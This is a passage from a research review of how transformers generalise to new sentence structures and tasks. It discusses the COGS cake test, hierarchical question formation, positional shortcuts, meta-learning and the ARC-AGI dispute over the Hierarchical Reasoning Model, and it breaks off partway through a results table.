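Transformers can acquire something like this assumption from suitable data. When Moisio and colleagues added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set, accuracy on the cake test rose from about 2% to 92%, though still no training subject contained a prepositional phrase. The new data ruled out some rival rules. In "A dog eating a bone saw a cat", for example, the nearest noun before "saw" is "bone", but the subject is "dog", so the nearest-noun rule fails. Ruling out that rule was not enough, because adding such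 phrases only to subjects helped very little. The larger gains came when noun phrases of several kinds appeared as both subjects and objects. The 2019 definition doesn't capture these differences, because it classes tasks only as fair or unfair, and this task was unfair both before and after the additions.

#### What people can do

Moisio and colleagues also argue that people understand structures they have never met. Their example has a long clause about a hedgehog, its cake and its burrow as its subject, and most readers will follow it without having seen that exact structure before. But those readers have years of experience with English, including countless subjects with phrases attached, so they did not learn the language from sentences that lacked such subjects. Kim and Smolensky (2024) made a closer comparison by studying adults learning an artificial language, although adults bring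 habits from their first language.

The example shows that the expectation is reasonable if the goal is a model that generalises as people do, but it doesn't show that the COGS training set contains enough information to settle the right answer. The cake test usefully tests what a model assumes when the data leave a choice, which researchers call its inductive bias. Failing it is good evidence that the model lacks a bias most people have, but poor evidence that the model cannot learn a rule from data that settle it.

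### Which verb moves to the front?

Linguists have long studied such biases through English questions. Either of two rules can explain how "The dog does bark" becomes "Does the dog bark?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires some analysis of the sentence's structure. For "The dog that does bark doesn't bite", the hierarchical rule gives "Doesn't the dog that does bark bite?", but the linear rule gives "Does the dog that bark doesn't bite?"

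Children consistently follow the hierarchical rule. Noam Chomsky argued that they cannot learn it from examples, because they hear too few sentences that distinguish it from other rules, and so must have an inborn bias towards hierarchical syntax. Other linguists dispute that such sentences are so rare.

McCoy and colleagues turned this into a test for neural networks in 2020. Each input is a statement followed by a marker for whether the model should copy the statement or turn it into a question. In training, the statements to be turned into questions never have a clause attached to the subject, so both rules always give the right answer. In the test, every statement has such a clause, and only the hierarchical rule's answer counts as correct. The model may have copied many statements with this structure during training, but none of them came with the question marker.

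*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) summarises later work, in which standard networks mostly failed to learn the hierarchical rule. The exceptions had special help, such as the correct parse tree of each sentence, pretraining on large amounts of text, training on meanings, or training that continued long after the score on familiar data had stopped improving.

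DuSell and Cotterell instead changed the architecture by adding a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which helps keep track of unfinished clauses. They trained their networks only on ordinary sentences and questions. One network produced the entire hierarchical question correctly in 32% of test cases on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. The networks had no additional evidence about which rule was right, so the architecture must have made the difference.

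#### When 0% is the right result

An experiment in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) shows how much a score depends on the experimenter's choice of rule. The training data combined 100,000 ambiguous examples with 10,000 that were consistent only with the linear rule. The transformer's score for hierarchical generalisation fell to 0% after a few thousand training steps and stayed there. The model had learned the linear rule, which, unlike the hierarchical rule, fitted all its data. If a model trained only on the ambiguous examples behaved identically, it would also score 0%, but many readers would call that a failure to generalise.

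Checking whether wrong answers follow a rival rule is therefore useful. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) does this by measuring the probability a model assigns to the main clause's auxiliary at the start of the question. A low probability suggests that the model chose a different verb. By contrast, a score that requires the whole question to be correct also falls when the model picks the right verb but makes a mistake later.

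#### Hints in the rest of the data

The training data can favour one rule without contradicting the other. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions and changed only the statements that the model had to copy. In one training set, every statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dog that does bark doesn't bite". In another, the clauses all came at the end, as in "The dog does chase the cats that do run". A third had no statements to copy. They trained 50 transformers on each set, each with a different seed.

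Every model scored 100% on familiar kinds of input. When no copied statements had clauses in the middle, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements had such clauses, the models strongly favoured it. The linear rule for questions still fitted all the data, because copying a statement gives no direct evidence about how to form a question. Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to next-word prediction. If a clause separates a subject from its verb, nearby words are a poor guide to the verb's form, so tracking the sentence's structure becomes useful. Once the model does this for copying, it can use the same information for questions.

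A similar effect appeared in another task, changing verbs from past to present. The model has to make each verb agree with its subject, but it could instead learn to make the verb agree with the most recent noun. In training, the subject and the most recent noun were always both singular or both plural, so either rule worked. When only 5% of the training sentences had a clause in the middle, most models did worse than chance on one kind of test sentence and about as well as chance on the other. At higher shares, up to 50%, most models succeeded on both.

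When the training data were mixed, the outcome often depended on the random seed. In a further experiment with questions, Qin and colleagues trained models on 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements, varying the proportions of the two kinds of statement. They tested each model every 2,000 training steps and recorded how much its accuracy on new questions changed between tests. In some runs this accuracy swung up and down throughout training, while accuracy on familiar data remained steady. In the runs that settled, accuracy on new questions ended at either 100% or 0%. Both results occurred when a tenth of the examples favoured the linear rule, so models with identical data and settings could learn opposite rules, and averaging such runs could give an accuracy of 50% that no individual run had.

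Qin and colleagues also found that models trained on few different sentence structures tended to memorise individual patterns instead of following either rule. When the data had many structures, training more often settled on a general rule, and the share of clauses in the middle influenced which one.

To separate a model's bias from its evidence, one can train the same model on two datasets that differ only in whether they contain sentences that show which rule is right. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does this with Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. One version leaves out the sentences that support the hierarchical rule. The other replaces some of the ambiguous sentences with such sentences, so both versions have the same number of tokens.

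### A shortcut that always works in training

Even data that favour neither rule can affect which one a model learns. Kawata, Song and colleagues demonstrated this in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), using a copying task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each sequence contains a special trigger token twice, and the rest is random filler. When the trigger appears for the second time, the model has to output the token that followed it the first time.

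In every training sequence, the filler before the first trigger is as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger. With three filler tokens in each gap, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. Two rules therefore give the right answer on every training sequence. The first is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it, which is what an attention mechanism called an induction head does. The second is a positional shortcut that copies the token at half the current position, rounded up.

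The test uses unequal gaps but keeps the total length within the range seen in training. If the gaps have one and five filler tokens, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer moves to position 3. The shortcut copies the filler token at position 5, while the induction head still finds the answer. Length cannot explain a failure here, because only the spacing is new.

Kawata and colleagues varied the size of the gaps from one training sequence to the next, always keeping the two gaps within a sequence equal. Models trained on one or a few gap sizes tended to learn the shortcut, while models trained on a wide range learned the induction head, even though the shortcut was just as accurate on their training data.

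The mathematical analysis shows why. In the model studied, the shortcut is not a single rule about halves but a set of separate links, such as "from position 9, look at position 5" and "from position 11, look at position 6". Each link gains strength only from sequences with one gap size. The link from a trigger to the token after its earlier occurrence gains strength from all of them. If q is the probability of gap size ℓ in training, the balance depends on this ratio:

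R = (largest value of q/ℓ) ÷ (sum of q/ℓ over all gap sizes)

The division by ℓ accounts for attention being spread evenly at first, which gives each position in a longer sequence a smaller share of the first update. R is 1 with a single gap size and 0.27 with gaps of 3 to 8 in equal proportions. With gaps of 13 to 18, there are still six gap sizes, but R is 0.20 because no single size dominates the sum.

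Kawata and colleagues prove that the model generalises to all spacings up to its maximum length if R is below a certain threshold, and that it fails on some spacings if R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers make the induction head harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own link and gets only a fraction of the examples.

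The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large update to each of its two sets of parameters, and the model's input includes the identity of the previous token. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer in the usual way. It too generalised better as the range of gap sizes grew, though the change was less sharp. When they checked its errors, they found that it copied the token at the halfway position less often as the range widened. This makes it much more likely that the shortcut caused the failures.

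It is unclear how far this extends to other models. The analysed model represents each position with a separate symbol, so what it learns about position 9 doesn't carry over to position 11. A positional encoding that made "halfway back" a single operation might keep the shortcut strong even with varied gaps. Kawata and colleagues leave such encodings to future work.

### How much of the range must training cover?

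Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how varied a transformer's training data must be before the model stops using a specialised solution. In their experiments, each task is a hidden list of ten weights. The model is given up to 50 examples, each with ten input numbers and an output, which is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. To predict the output for a new input, the model has to work out the weights from the examples. This is called in-context learning because the model learns from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters.

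Each task's weights form a vector of length 1, so the tasks are points on the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Goddard and colleagues trained models only on tasks from a cap around one pole. The angle from the pole to the cap's edge ranged from 15° to 180°, where 180° covers the whole sphere. They tested each model on narrow bands at different distances from the pole.

Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on caps of about 120° or more did almost equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. The threshold stayed near 120° for transformers with two, three and ten layers and for tasks with fewer dimensions, but it was about 135° when the outputs contained random noise.

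A cap that extends 120° from its centre covers 75% of a sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, more than the two thirds the angle suggests. In the main experiment, the models therefore generalised fully only after training had covered nearly all of the possible tasks. Even when the cap was large, the models did badly on new tasks inside it if Goddard and colleagues had drawn only a few different training tasks from it.

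These results also show that the rule that fits the training data best need not generalise. If all training tasks come from a cap, the best strategy for those tasks is to assume that the weights lie inside it. This assumption helps when there are few examples, and the models trained on small caps did beat ordinary least squares, the standard general method, on short inputs. But it rules out the correct weights for any task outside the cap. The models trained on large caps behaved more like least squares, and they generalised because they had not learned the best strategy for their own training distribution.

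The 120° threshold does not hold for every task. In two experiments with nonlinear functions, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how Goddard and colleagues arranged the weights on spheres. These results also do not show structural generalisation in the strict sense, because the new tasks have different weights but the same form. The angle between two tasks on a sphere is a natural measure of their similarity. Sentences and programs have no equally obvious measure, so one cannot use these results to calculate how many kinds of subject a COGS model would need to see.

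## When a model succeeds on new structures, has it learned the rule?

A model that has learned a rule gives the right output for every input the rule covers. Most tasks have unlimited inputs, so researchers test a sample of new structures and infer how the model would perform on the rest. A high score on that sample is evidence that the model has learned the rule, but a model that has learned something much narrower can often get the same score. Pruthi and colleagues found a case where many new sequences of operations were equivalent to familiar ones. A model can also succeed without learning the full rule when the new inputs have no such equivalents.

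### Missing values between familiar ones

Valle and Reid provide the clearest demonstration. They kept the task, the network and the amount of training the same and changed only the hold-out pattern. They did this for two bracket tasks. In the first, described earlier, the model outputs the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. In the second, it outputs the opening brackets of the largest group of sibling brackets that are all empty. For `([]{}())` the answer is `[{(`. The structural parameter is nesting depth in the first task and group size in the second.

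For each task they chose 24 values of this parameter and split them into training, validation and test sets in six ways. Every string had 32 bracket pairs, so the inputs never became longer. Each model had four layers and about a million parameters, and was trained on about 1.5 million strings. The table gives the average exact-match accuracy on the test values over ten seeds. In the columns marked "with steps", the model generated intermediate steps before its answer.

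| Values withheld | Deepest path, answer only | Deepest path, with steps | Largest group, answer only | Largest group, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 93.6% | 95.4% | 91.7% | 97.8% |
| Two blocks | 94.6% | 98.7% | 76.9% | 97.3% |
| Every second value | 98.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 97.7% |
| Middle | 80.5% | 98.0% | 85.8% | 97.1% |
| Highest | 50.9% | 66.7% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Lowest | 39.6% | 21.6% | 43.9% | 41.0% |

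Depending on which row they ran, a researcher could report that tiny transformers handle new nesting depths almost perfectly (the third row) or that they mostly fail (the last row). A model that could find the deepest path at any depth would do about equally well in every row, so the 93.6% for scattered depths supports a smaller claim, that these models can fill gaps between depths they know. No version extrapolated very far. Even the averages for the highest and lowest values are hard to interpret, because accuracy on a single withheld value could be anything from zero to perfect.

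The low scores are ambiguous because, as noted earlier, the structural parameter is also the length of the answer in both the path and group tasks. A model might be able to find the path or group but unable to write it out.

In Valle and Reid's experiment with a single training depth and length, accuracy was 34.9% on new lengths and 0.0% on new depths. They also repeated this experiment using longer strings and the second task. In the repeats, accuracy ranged from 1.8% to 91.1% on new lengths but never exceeded 0.2% on new depths or group sizes. Here too, the models were trained on only one answer length.

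The high scores also depend on how Valle and Reid selected their models. They checked each model every 500 training steps on validation values, which were also absent from training, and reported results for the version that did best on them. They chose the learning rate in a similar way. The test values were separate, so no answers leaked, but the selection still used some new structures. Someone who had only familiar structures would have to choose a version without knowing how well it handled new ones. That could make a large difference, since Qin and colleagues saw accuracy on new questions rise and fall while accuracy on familiar ones stayed steady.

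### Right answers from wrong steps

Valle and Reid tested whether a model is more likely to learn a general procedure if it has to write the procedure out, using what they call protoreasoning traces. In the deepest-path task, each step of a trace copies the string without its shallowest remaining empty pair, until only a single path is left. For `([]{()})`, one step removes the square brackets and leaves `({()})`, from which the model can read off the answer `({(`. At test time the model gets only the original string and has to write the trace itself.

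Traces helped most at intermediate depths, where they raised deepest-path accuracy from 80.5% to 98.0%. They also helped at the highest depths but lowered accuracy at the lowest. With 32 pairs, a string of depth 20 needs 12 removals and a string of depth 8 needs 24, so testing the model on shallow strings also tests it on longer traces than those it was trained on.

Two additions to the training method were also important. The first skipped 15% of the steps at random, and the second left gaps in the position numbers so that training covered a wider range of them. Without either addition, traces reduced deepest-path accuracy on scattered depths from 88.9% to 59.8%. In the group task, where traces are much shorter, traces helped even without these additions.

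To test whether the content of the traces mattered, Valle and Reid replaced it with dots during training. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 9.8% on scattered depths and to zero on the highest depths, so extra tokens alone cannot explain the benefit of traces. But models that wrote no trace reached 93.6% on scattered depths, so the dots must have done harm, perhaps because the models could not work out how many to write. The fall to 9.8% therefore exaggerates how much the content contributes, and the comparison with models that only give answers is a better guide.

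Traces also give some evidence about how a model reached its answer. On the lowest depths, 8.6% of outputs had a valid trace and a correct answer, while 13.0% had an invalid trace and a correct answer, so more than half of the successes there did not come from correctly carrying out the written procedure. In the scattered pattern, the figures were 89.7% and 5.7%. Some of the invalid traces may be harmless, because a trace counts as valid only if its steps follow the order of the reference solution. The opposite error occurred on the largest group sizes, where 17.0% of outputs had a valid trace but a wrong answer.

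### Lengths that another task supplied

A model can also succeed on an input unlike any training example of its task because training on a different task has covered the missing part. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this effect in *Extrapolation by Association*. They trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the ones digit first. Models trained only on this task failed on longer numbers. For other models, they added training on two simpler tasks with numbers of up to 32 digits, which were adding each column without carrying and marking where carries occur.

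With this help, some models could add numbers of 17 to 32 digits, although no sum in their training was that long. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy remained low.

The two simpler tasks contain almost everything the longer sums require. For 47 + 38, adding without carrying gives 5 in the ones column and 7 in the tens column, and the other task gives the carry into the tens, so the model only has to add the 1. It still had to combine the two skills at lengths where it had never seen them combined, which is an achievement. But the statement "trained on 16-digit sums, the model adds 32-digit numbers" leaves out the training data that made this possible.

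Cai and colleagues also tested whether longer inputs of any kind would be enough. When the second task was to copy the first of the two numbers, the inputs were equally long and in the same format, but addition did not improve beyond 16 digits. Using only one of the two helpful tasks gave weaker results than using both. Cai and colleagues found similar transfer in several other pairs of tasks, such as two ways of finding a path through a maze, where each task extended the range of the other.

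The effect varied noticeably across five runs that differed only in their starting parameters. Within a run, accuracy on 17 to 32 digits fluctuated throughout training, while accuracy on up to 16 digits rose quickly and stayed high. The low accuracy beyond 32 digits fits the idea that the model's range on addition came from the other tasks. It doesn't prove that the model lacks a general method for addition, because those inputs also use positions the model had not been trained on in any task.

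Valle and Reid hoped for a similar benefit between their two bracket tasks. They trained models on both at once and withheld different structures from each, so that a depth missing from one task still occurred in the inputs of the other. Accuracy did not improve. When every second depth was missing, the accuracy of models that gave only answers fell from 98.5% to 62.7% on the deepest-path task, and results varied widely between seeds. However, the total number of training steps stayed the same, so the models trained less on each task, which could have hidden a small benefit. The bracket tasks also differ from the addition tasks in that neither computes part of the other's answer.

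When a pretrained model succeeds on new structures, it is very hard to rule out that pretraining helped. Cai and colleagues took versions of a small language model, SmolLM, from successive points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on short sums and mazes. Versions that had processed more text did better on longer sums and mazes, even though the model could not do addition before fine-tuning and had never seen the symbols in the mazes.

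### Two facts to combine

Success on one test of novelty is also a poor predictor of success on another that looks almost the same. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts and on conclusions that follow from two of them. Their composition task links two facts in a chain. Given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", the model should conclude that Barack's wife was born in 1964, without writing down the intermediate step.

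The training data contained all the basic facts, but the researchers chose 5% of them and left out every conclusion that used one of these. The first test asked for new conclusions from the other 95% of the facts. The second asked for conclusions from the chosen 5%, which the model knew but had never used in a chain.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had fitted its training data, but its accuracy on the first test had not gone above 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, that accuracy was almost perfect, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on the second test stayed at zero, even after two million steps. Neither more data of the same kind nor larger models changed that.

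This model had learned to chain only facts that had already appeared in chains. The first test alone would have given strong grounds for the broader conclusion that transformers learn to chain facts if they train for long enough.

In the second task, comparison, the model learns the values of several attributes, such as age, for 1,000 invented people or things, and has to tell which of two has the higher value for an attribute. As before, the researchers kept some facts (this time 10%) out of every comparison during training. The model did learn to compare these facts, again after long training. It had failed completely on the first task, even though both tasks require combining two known facts and both test the model on facts it had not used that way in training.

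Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to where the network stores its facts. In composition, it looks up the second fact in later layers than the first, and training stores a fact in those later layers only if it appears as the second step of some chain. In comparison, the network looks up both facts in the same layers. A variant that shares parameters between layers did better on composition, which fits this account. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports from later experiments with such models that delayed success and an internal path through the intermediate fact can each occur without the other, and that even a model with such a path may not generalise to new facts as expected.

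The failure can also be gradual. On Pruthi and colleagues' string operations, models did steadily worse as positions and neighbours differed more from those in training, even when the models had been trained on every intermediate result.

None of these tests requires structural generalisation. A chain of two facts is a familiar arrangement and only the choice of facts is new, so the tests are closer to measuring lexical generalisation. Even the comparison model's success does not show that it could handle a new arrangement, such as ranking three people after training only on pairs.

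### Practice with new words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters to handle one particular kind of novelty. They trained it on 100,000 small artificial languages, each with four words for coloured discs and three words for operations. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next. In one language, "dax" means a red disc and "fep" means that the disc before it appears three times, so "dax fep" means three red discs. The model received up to 14 translated examples and had to translate a new phrase. Often the phrase contained a colour word that the examples had shown only on its own.

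Lake and Baroni call this meta-learning for compositionality, because the model is trained to learn in context from one new language after another. They also tested 25 people on one such language, whose rules they had kept out of the training set, and people answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The most systematic of ten trained models got everything right when it chose its most probable answers, and 82.4% right when its answers were sampled according to their probabilities. The training answers included typical human mistakes at about the human rate, which makes the similarity between 82.4% and 80.7% less impressive.

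Meta-learning also greatly reduced errors on parts of two benchmarks described earlier, SCAN and COGS. In one SCAN test, the training data show the word "jump" only on its own, and the test uses it in longer commands. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of these commands wrong, and meta-learning reduced the error rate to 0.22%. On the 18 lexical categories of COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But on the three structural categories of COGS, and on a SCAN test with longer outputs, the error rate with meta-learning was 100%.

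This pattern is consistent with the training. For the benchmarks, Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of words of the same type, so the model practised using words in new ways but had no such practice with new sentence structures. In the artificial languages, however, the model got 77.8% of the answers right when both the phrase and its translation were longer than any example in the input. Those phrases were long for that language, but the model had already practised on thousands of languages with translations of up to eight discs.

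Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new language resembles those in training, even if the phrases being tested are unlike the examples given for that language, but that it does not by itself extend to new kinds of language. The paper's title and its claim to have answered a famous challenge in cognitive science suggest a much broader result.

#### What the re-tests found

That challenge came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued in 1988 that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John", and that neural networks don't explain why such abilities go together. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) examined how new Lake and Baroni's test languages were. It compared only the set of three operations in each language, ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation.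 The sets in 179 of the 200 validation languages had already occurred in training.

This weakens the claim that the languages were new, but the model still had to work out from the examples which word stood for which operation. Comparing its accuracy on the 21 languages with new sets of operations with its accuracy on the other 179 would show how much the overlap mattered.

Woydt and colleagues also found languages on which the released model did badly, getting 41%, 52% and 54% right on the worst three. In the worst one, it confused a word for "twice" with a word for "three times". The only example of "twice" was a phrase that applied both words to one disc and gave six discs. This is enough to settle the meaning, since two words for "three times" would have given nine, but the model didn't reliably make that inference.

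These are the three worst results out of 200, so they do not describe typical performance. Some of the supposed errors involve phrases that can be grouped in two ways, so the "right" answer depends partly on the experimenter's choice. And if the released model is the version trained to imitate human mistakes, some inconsistency was part of its training target. The most telling result comes from new phrases that Woydt and colleagues wrote for one of the languages. A rule about word order should not depend on which colours are involved, but the model, which usually grouped the words in the same (unintended) way, switched to another grouping for a few combinations of colours.

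Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the model on languages slightly outside the training range. Training had included operations such as repeating a disc five times, but none that repeated it nine times, because no translation could have more than eight discs. Every language also had exactly four colour words and three operations. They found that the model struggled with rules even slightly outside such limits and was inconsistent on many problems within them. Lake and Baroni, however, report that their best model learned some operations absent from training. The two results are compatible if success depends on which operation is new, which is a good reason to name the operations instead of claiming that the model learns "new rules".

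Goodale and Mascarenhas also make the more basic objection that no test score could answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question. In a language with only four sentences, built from two names and one verb, a list of the sentences would produce perfect behaviour, but it would not explain why anyone who knows one of them knows them all. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the question to be about this explanation. This seems right about the 1988 argument, but tests can still help to predict whether a model will handle the next new phrase.

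The method may have wider uses. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends it from invented words to transformations of shapes on a grid and reports encouraging results. The paper also describes Lake and Baroni's tests on SCAN and COGS as lexical.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A public dispute in 2025 over the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark shows how much can depend on what counts as a new problem. Each puzzle in the benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to another grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 40.3% with a network of only 27 million parameters, trained from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%. The paper credited the network's design, in which a slow planning module directs a fast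 module that handles details, and presented it as a step towards general-purpose reasoning.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists a public best of 94.5%, achieved by combining several large models. The source of the small model's score is still instructive.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, investigated HRM in August 2025. Its report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, confirms that the model performed surprisingly well for its size. HRM scored 41% on the public puzzles and 32% on 100 non-public ones, though the two sets may differ in difficulty. ARC Prize would have expected about 10% or less on the non-public puzzles if the model had only fitted the public set. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the benchmark, HRM scored 2%.

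ARC Prize then changed parts of the system one at a time. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it came within about five percentage points of the original score without any tuning. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) likewise cites two studies that found the two-module design was not the main cause of the model's performance. A less prominent feature, feeding the output back into the system to revise it several times, made a larger difference. Allowing a single revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from revising during training. With only one pass at test time, a model trained with many revisions scored over 15 points higher than one trained without them.

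#### Had the model seen the puzzles before?

Most importantly, Wang, Li and colleagues trained their model on the example pairs of 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which they later tested it. The training data did not include the final grids or their solutions, but it did include the examples that show how each test puzzle works, in up to 1,000 versions with rotations, reflections and changed colours.

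When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles and trained only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of the performance therefore did not require learning from those 560 puzzles. The model could still have learned from some test puzzles how to solve others. ARC Prize didn't test this by training a separate model for each puzzle, but guessed that doing so would give about 21%, the score of an earlier system that works this way.

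In its fuller explanation, ARC Prize says that the model stores a separate procedure for each puzzle in its parameters during training, then applies that procedure to a new grid at test time. ARC Prize's summary is too harsh in attributing most of the performance to "memorizing solutions" to the test puzzles, because a model that had only memorised the example pairs could not solve a new grid. Solving the new grid shows generalisation within a puzzle, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can work out what to do in an unfamiliar puzzle.

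The published system cannot attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training. At test time it receives the grid and an identifier for the puzzle but not the example pairs, and it can learn which procedure goes with an identifier only through training. ARC Prize could test it on hidden puzzles because the system trained on their example pairs as part of the same nine-hour run.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested how much a smaller successor depends on these identifiers. With the correct identifiers, the model solved 40% of the puzzles at the first attempt. With a blank or random identifier it solved none, although the grids and the network were unchanged. This confirms that the model can't infer the procedure from the test grid alone. A person who saw only that grid would fail too, because removing the identifier removes all information about the examples. *What Limits Recursive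 Reasoning Models* (2026) still uses the same kind of test, and states that the identifier is the only link between the examples and the test grid.

A fairer test of reasoning about new puzzles would put the example pairs in the input and keep the parameters fixed, as Lake and Baroni did with their artificial languages. The model's creators told ARC Prize that they had tried this in earlier versions. They said it worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but the identifiers worked much better on ARC, where there were few puzzles to learn from.

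## When a model fails, is the new structure the reason?

A model that scores 0% on new structures may be unable to handle them, but the test may also contain something else new, or the model may never have learned the task properly. The cake test is the best-studied example. Since 2020, researchers have blamed its near-zero scores on the transformer architecture, then on the notation of the answers, and most recently on a lack of variety in the training sentences.

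### Blaming the architecture

With all five seeds, Kim and Linzen's transformers got almost every familiar kind of sentence right and none of the cake sentences. A model with five times as many parameters did no better overall. Kim and Linzen concluded that to do well on COGS, models need a stronger structural bias, a built-in tendency to treat sentences as phrases within phrases.

Yao and Koller found that BART and T5, two language models pretrained on ordinary text, also scored 0% on the cake test, while two parsers that build a tree for every sentence scored 78% and 93%. To check whether the logical notation was the problem, they had the models write out the sentence's syntax tree in one version and label each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on in another. BART scored 0% on both, and T5 scored 5% on the trees and 0% on the labels.

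The result for word labels is odd, because labelling these words takes hardly any grammar. A program that gave each word its most frequent label from the training data, ignoring the rest of the sentence, got 92% of the cake sentences right. T5 produced eleven labels for the nine words of "The baby on a tray in the house screamed". Those labels would have been correct for a sentence like "The girl saw a ball in the box on the table", where the prepositional phrases modify the object, as they do in training. T5 had apparently reproduced an output pattern from training. This failure doesn't show that T5 cannot analyse the new structure, because the task doesn't require it to.

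When Yao and Koller asked questions about the same sentences, such as "What burned?", BART got 99% right and T5 100%. A model can answer these questions by copying everything to the left of the verb, so these scores are weak evidence of grammatical ability. Still, scores on the same sentences ranged from 0% to 100% depending on what the model had to write.

### Blaming the notation

In the COGS answers, each thing is numbered by the position of its word in the sentence, counting from 0. The cake is number 3 in "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and number 1 in "The cake on the table burned". No training answer attaches a phrase to a thing numbered 1 or states where something is before stating what happened, but the cake test requires both. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, checked the outputs of models trained on the original data and found that none of them put the statement about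 the phrase first.

Wu and colleagues then changed the form of some training sentences without changing their meaning. In 5% of the sentences that had a phrase modifying the object, they moved the object to the front, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lended". Average accuracy over 20 seeds rose from 0% to 18.6%. Inserting "um" here and there, which shifts the words' position numbers, brought it to 20.5%.

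These gains show that notation and word order matter. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to the numbering, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim, because about four in five answers were still wrong. Most of the gain also came from sentences with the object at the front, which introduce a new construction as well as new numbers.

Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, includes both changes. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent numbering as correct. Transformers scored only 4.5% on its version of the cake test. Bruns (2025) reports in *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* that 20 transformers averaged 19.7% with the position numbers put back. The position numbers had evidently helped the models as well as hindered them.

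A task without any numbers gives the clearest evidence that numbering is not the whole cause. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained transformers to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which prepositional phrases modified only direct objects. Accuracy was 0.0% when the phrase moved to the subject, but 47.0% when it moved to the indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat." Neither position had a phrase in training, so absence alone cannot explain the difference. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that subjects are harder partly because no training sentence has a phrase so near its beginning. Indirect objects are not always easy, though, since Bruns's transformers averaged 13% in a similar test with ReCOGS sentences.

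#### What the wrong answers have in common

Bruns also analysed the models' mistakes on sentences with one verb and a doer to its left, counting only answers with a single mistake. Of 767 such mistakes by ten models, 740 named the noun nearest the verb as the doer, as if the table had burned. The nearest-noun rule predicts this mistake. Answers with several mistakes were also common, and the analysis does not explain them.

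Bruns wrote a solution by hand in RASP, a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out. The program compares each sentence with 19 fixed patterns and, when looking for the doer, skips any noun that follows a preposition. It builds no trees, yet it got 92.2% on the test where trained transformers averaged 19.7%. A transformer can therefore represent a good solution, but training did not find it. Adding a third or fourth layer to the trained models did not help.

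### Blaming a lack of variety

Wu and colleagues also added phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship" to both subjects and objects, and accuracy on the cake test rose to 24.7%. It reached 82.7% when the answers used the same label for these phrases as for prepositional ones, but that made the test mostly lexical, because "painting" was then another word of the same kind as "on".

Moisio and colleagues suspected that numbers and word order contributed little to the smaller gain. If these explained the gain, adding the phrases only to subjects should work just as well, because the unfamiliar numbers and positions occur there. When the team repeated the experiment with separate labels, accuracy was 32.0% with the new phrases on both subjects and objects, and 0.2% with the phrases only on subjects.

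Moisio and colleagues proposed that the deciding factor is type diversity, the number of different constructions of one grammatical type that appear in training. The original COGS has only three kinds of noun phrase: names, plain nouns, and nouns with a prepositional phrase. If many kinds occur as both subject and object, a model should be more likely to treat all noun phrases alike. They therefore added more kinds step by step, but never put prepositional phrases in subjects. The table shows the average accuracy over 12 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

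| Added to training (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Example | Accuracy on the cake test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a cat on a mat (objects only) | 1.7% (1.7) |
| Participial phrases on subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% (4.3) |
| Participial phrases on objects | a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% (8.5) |
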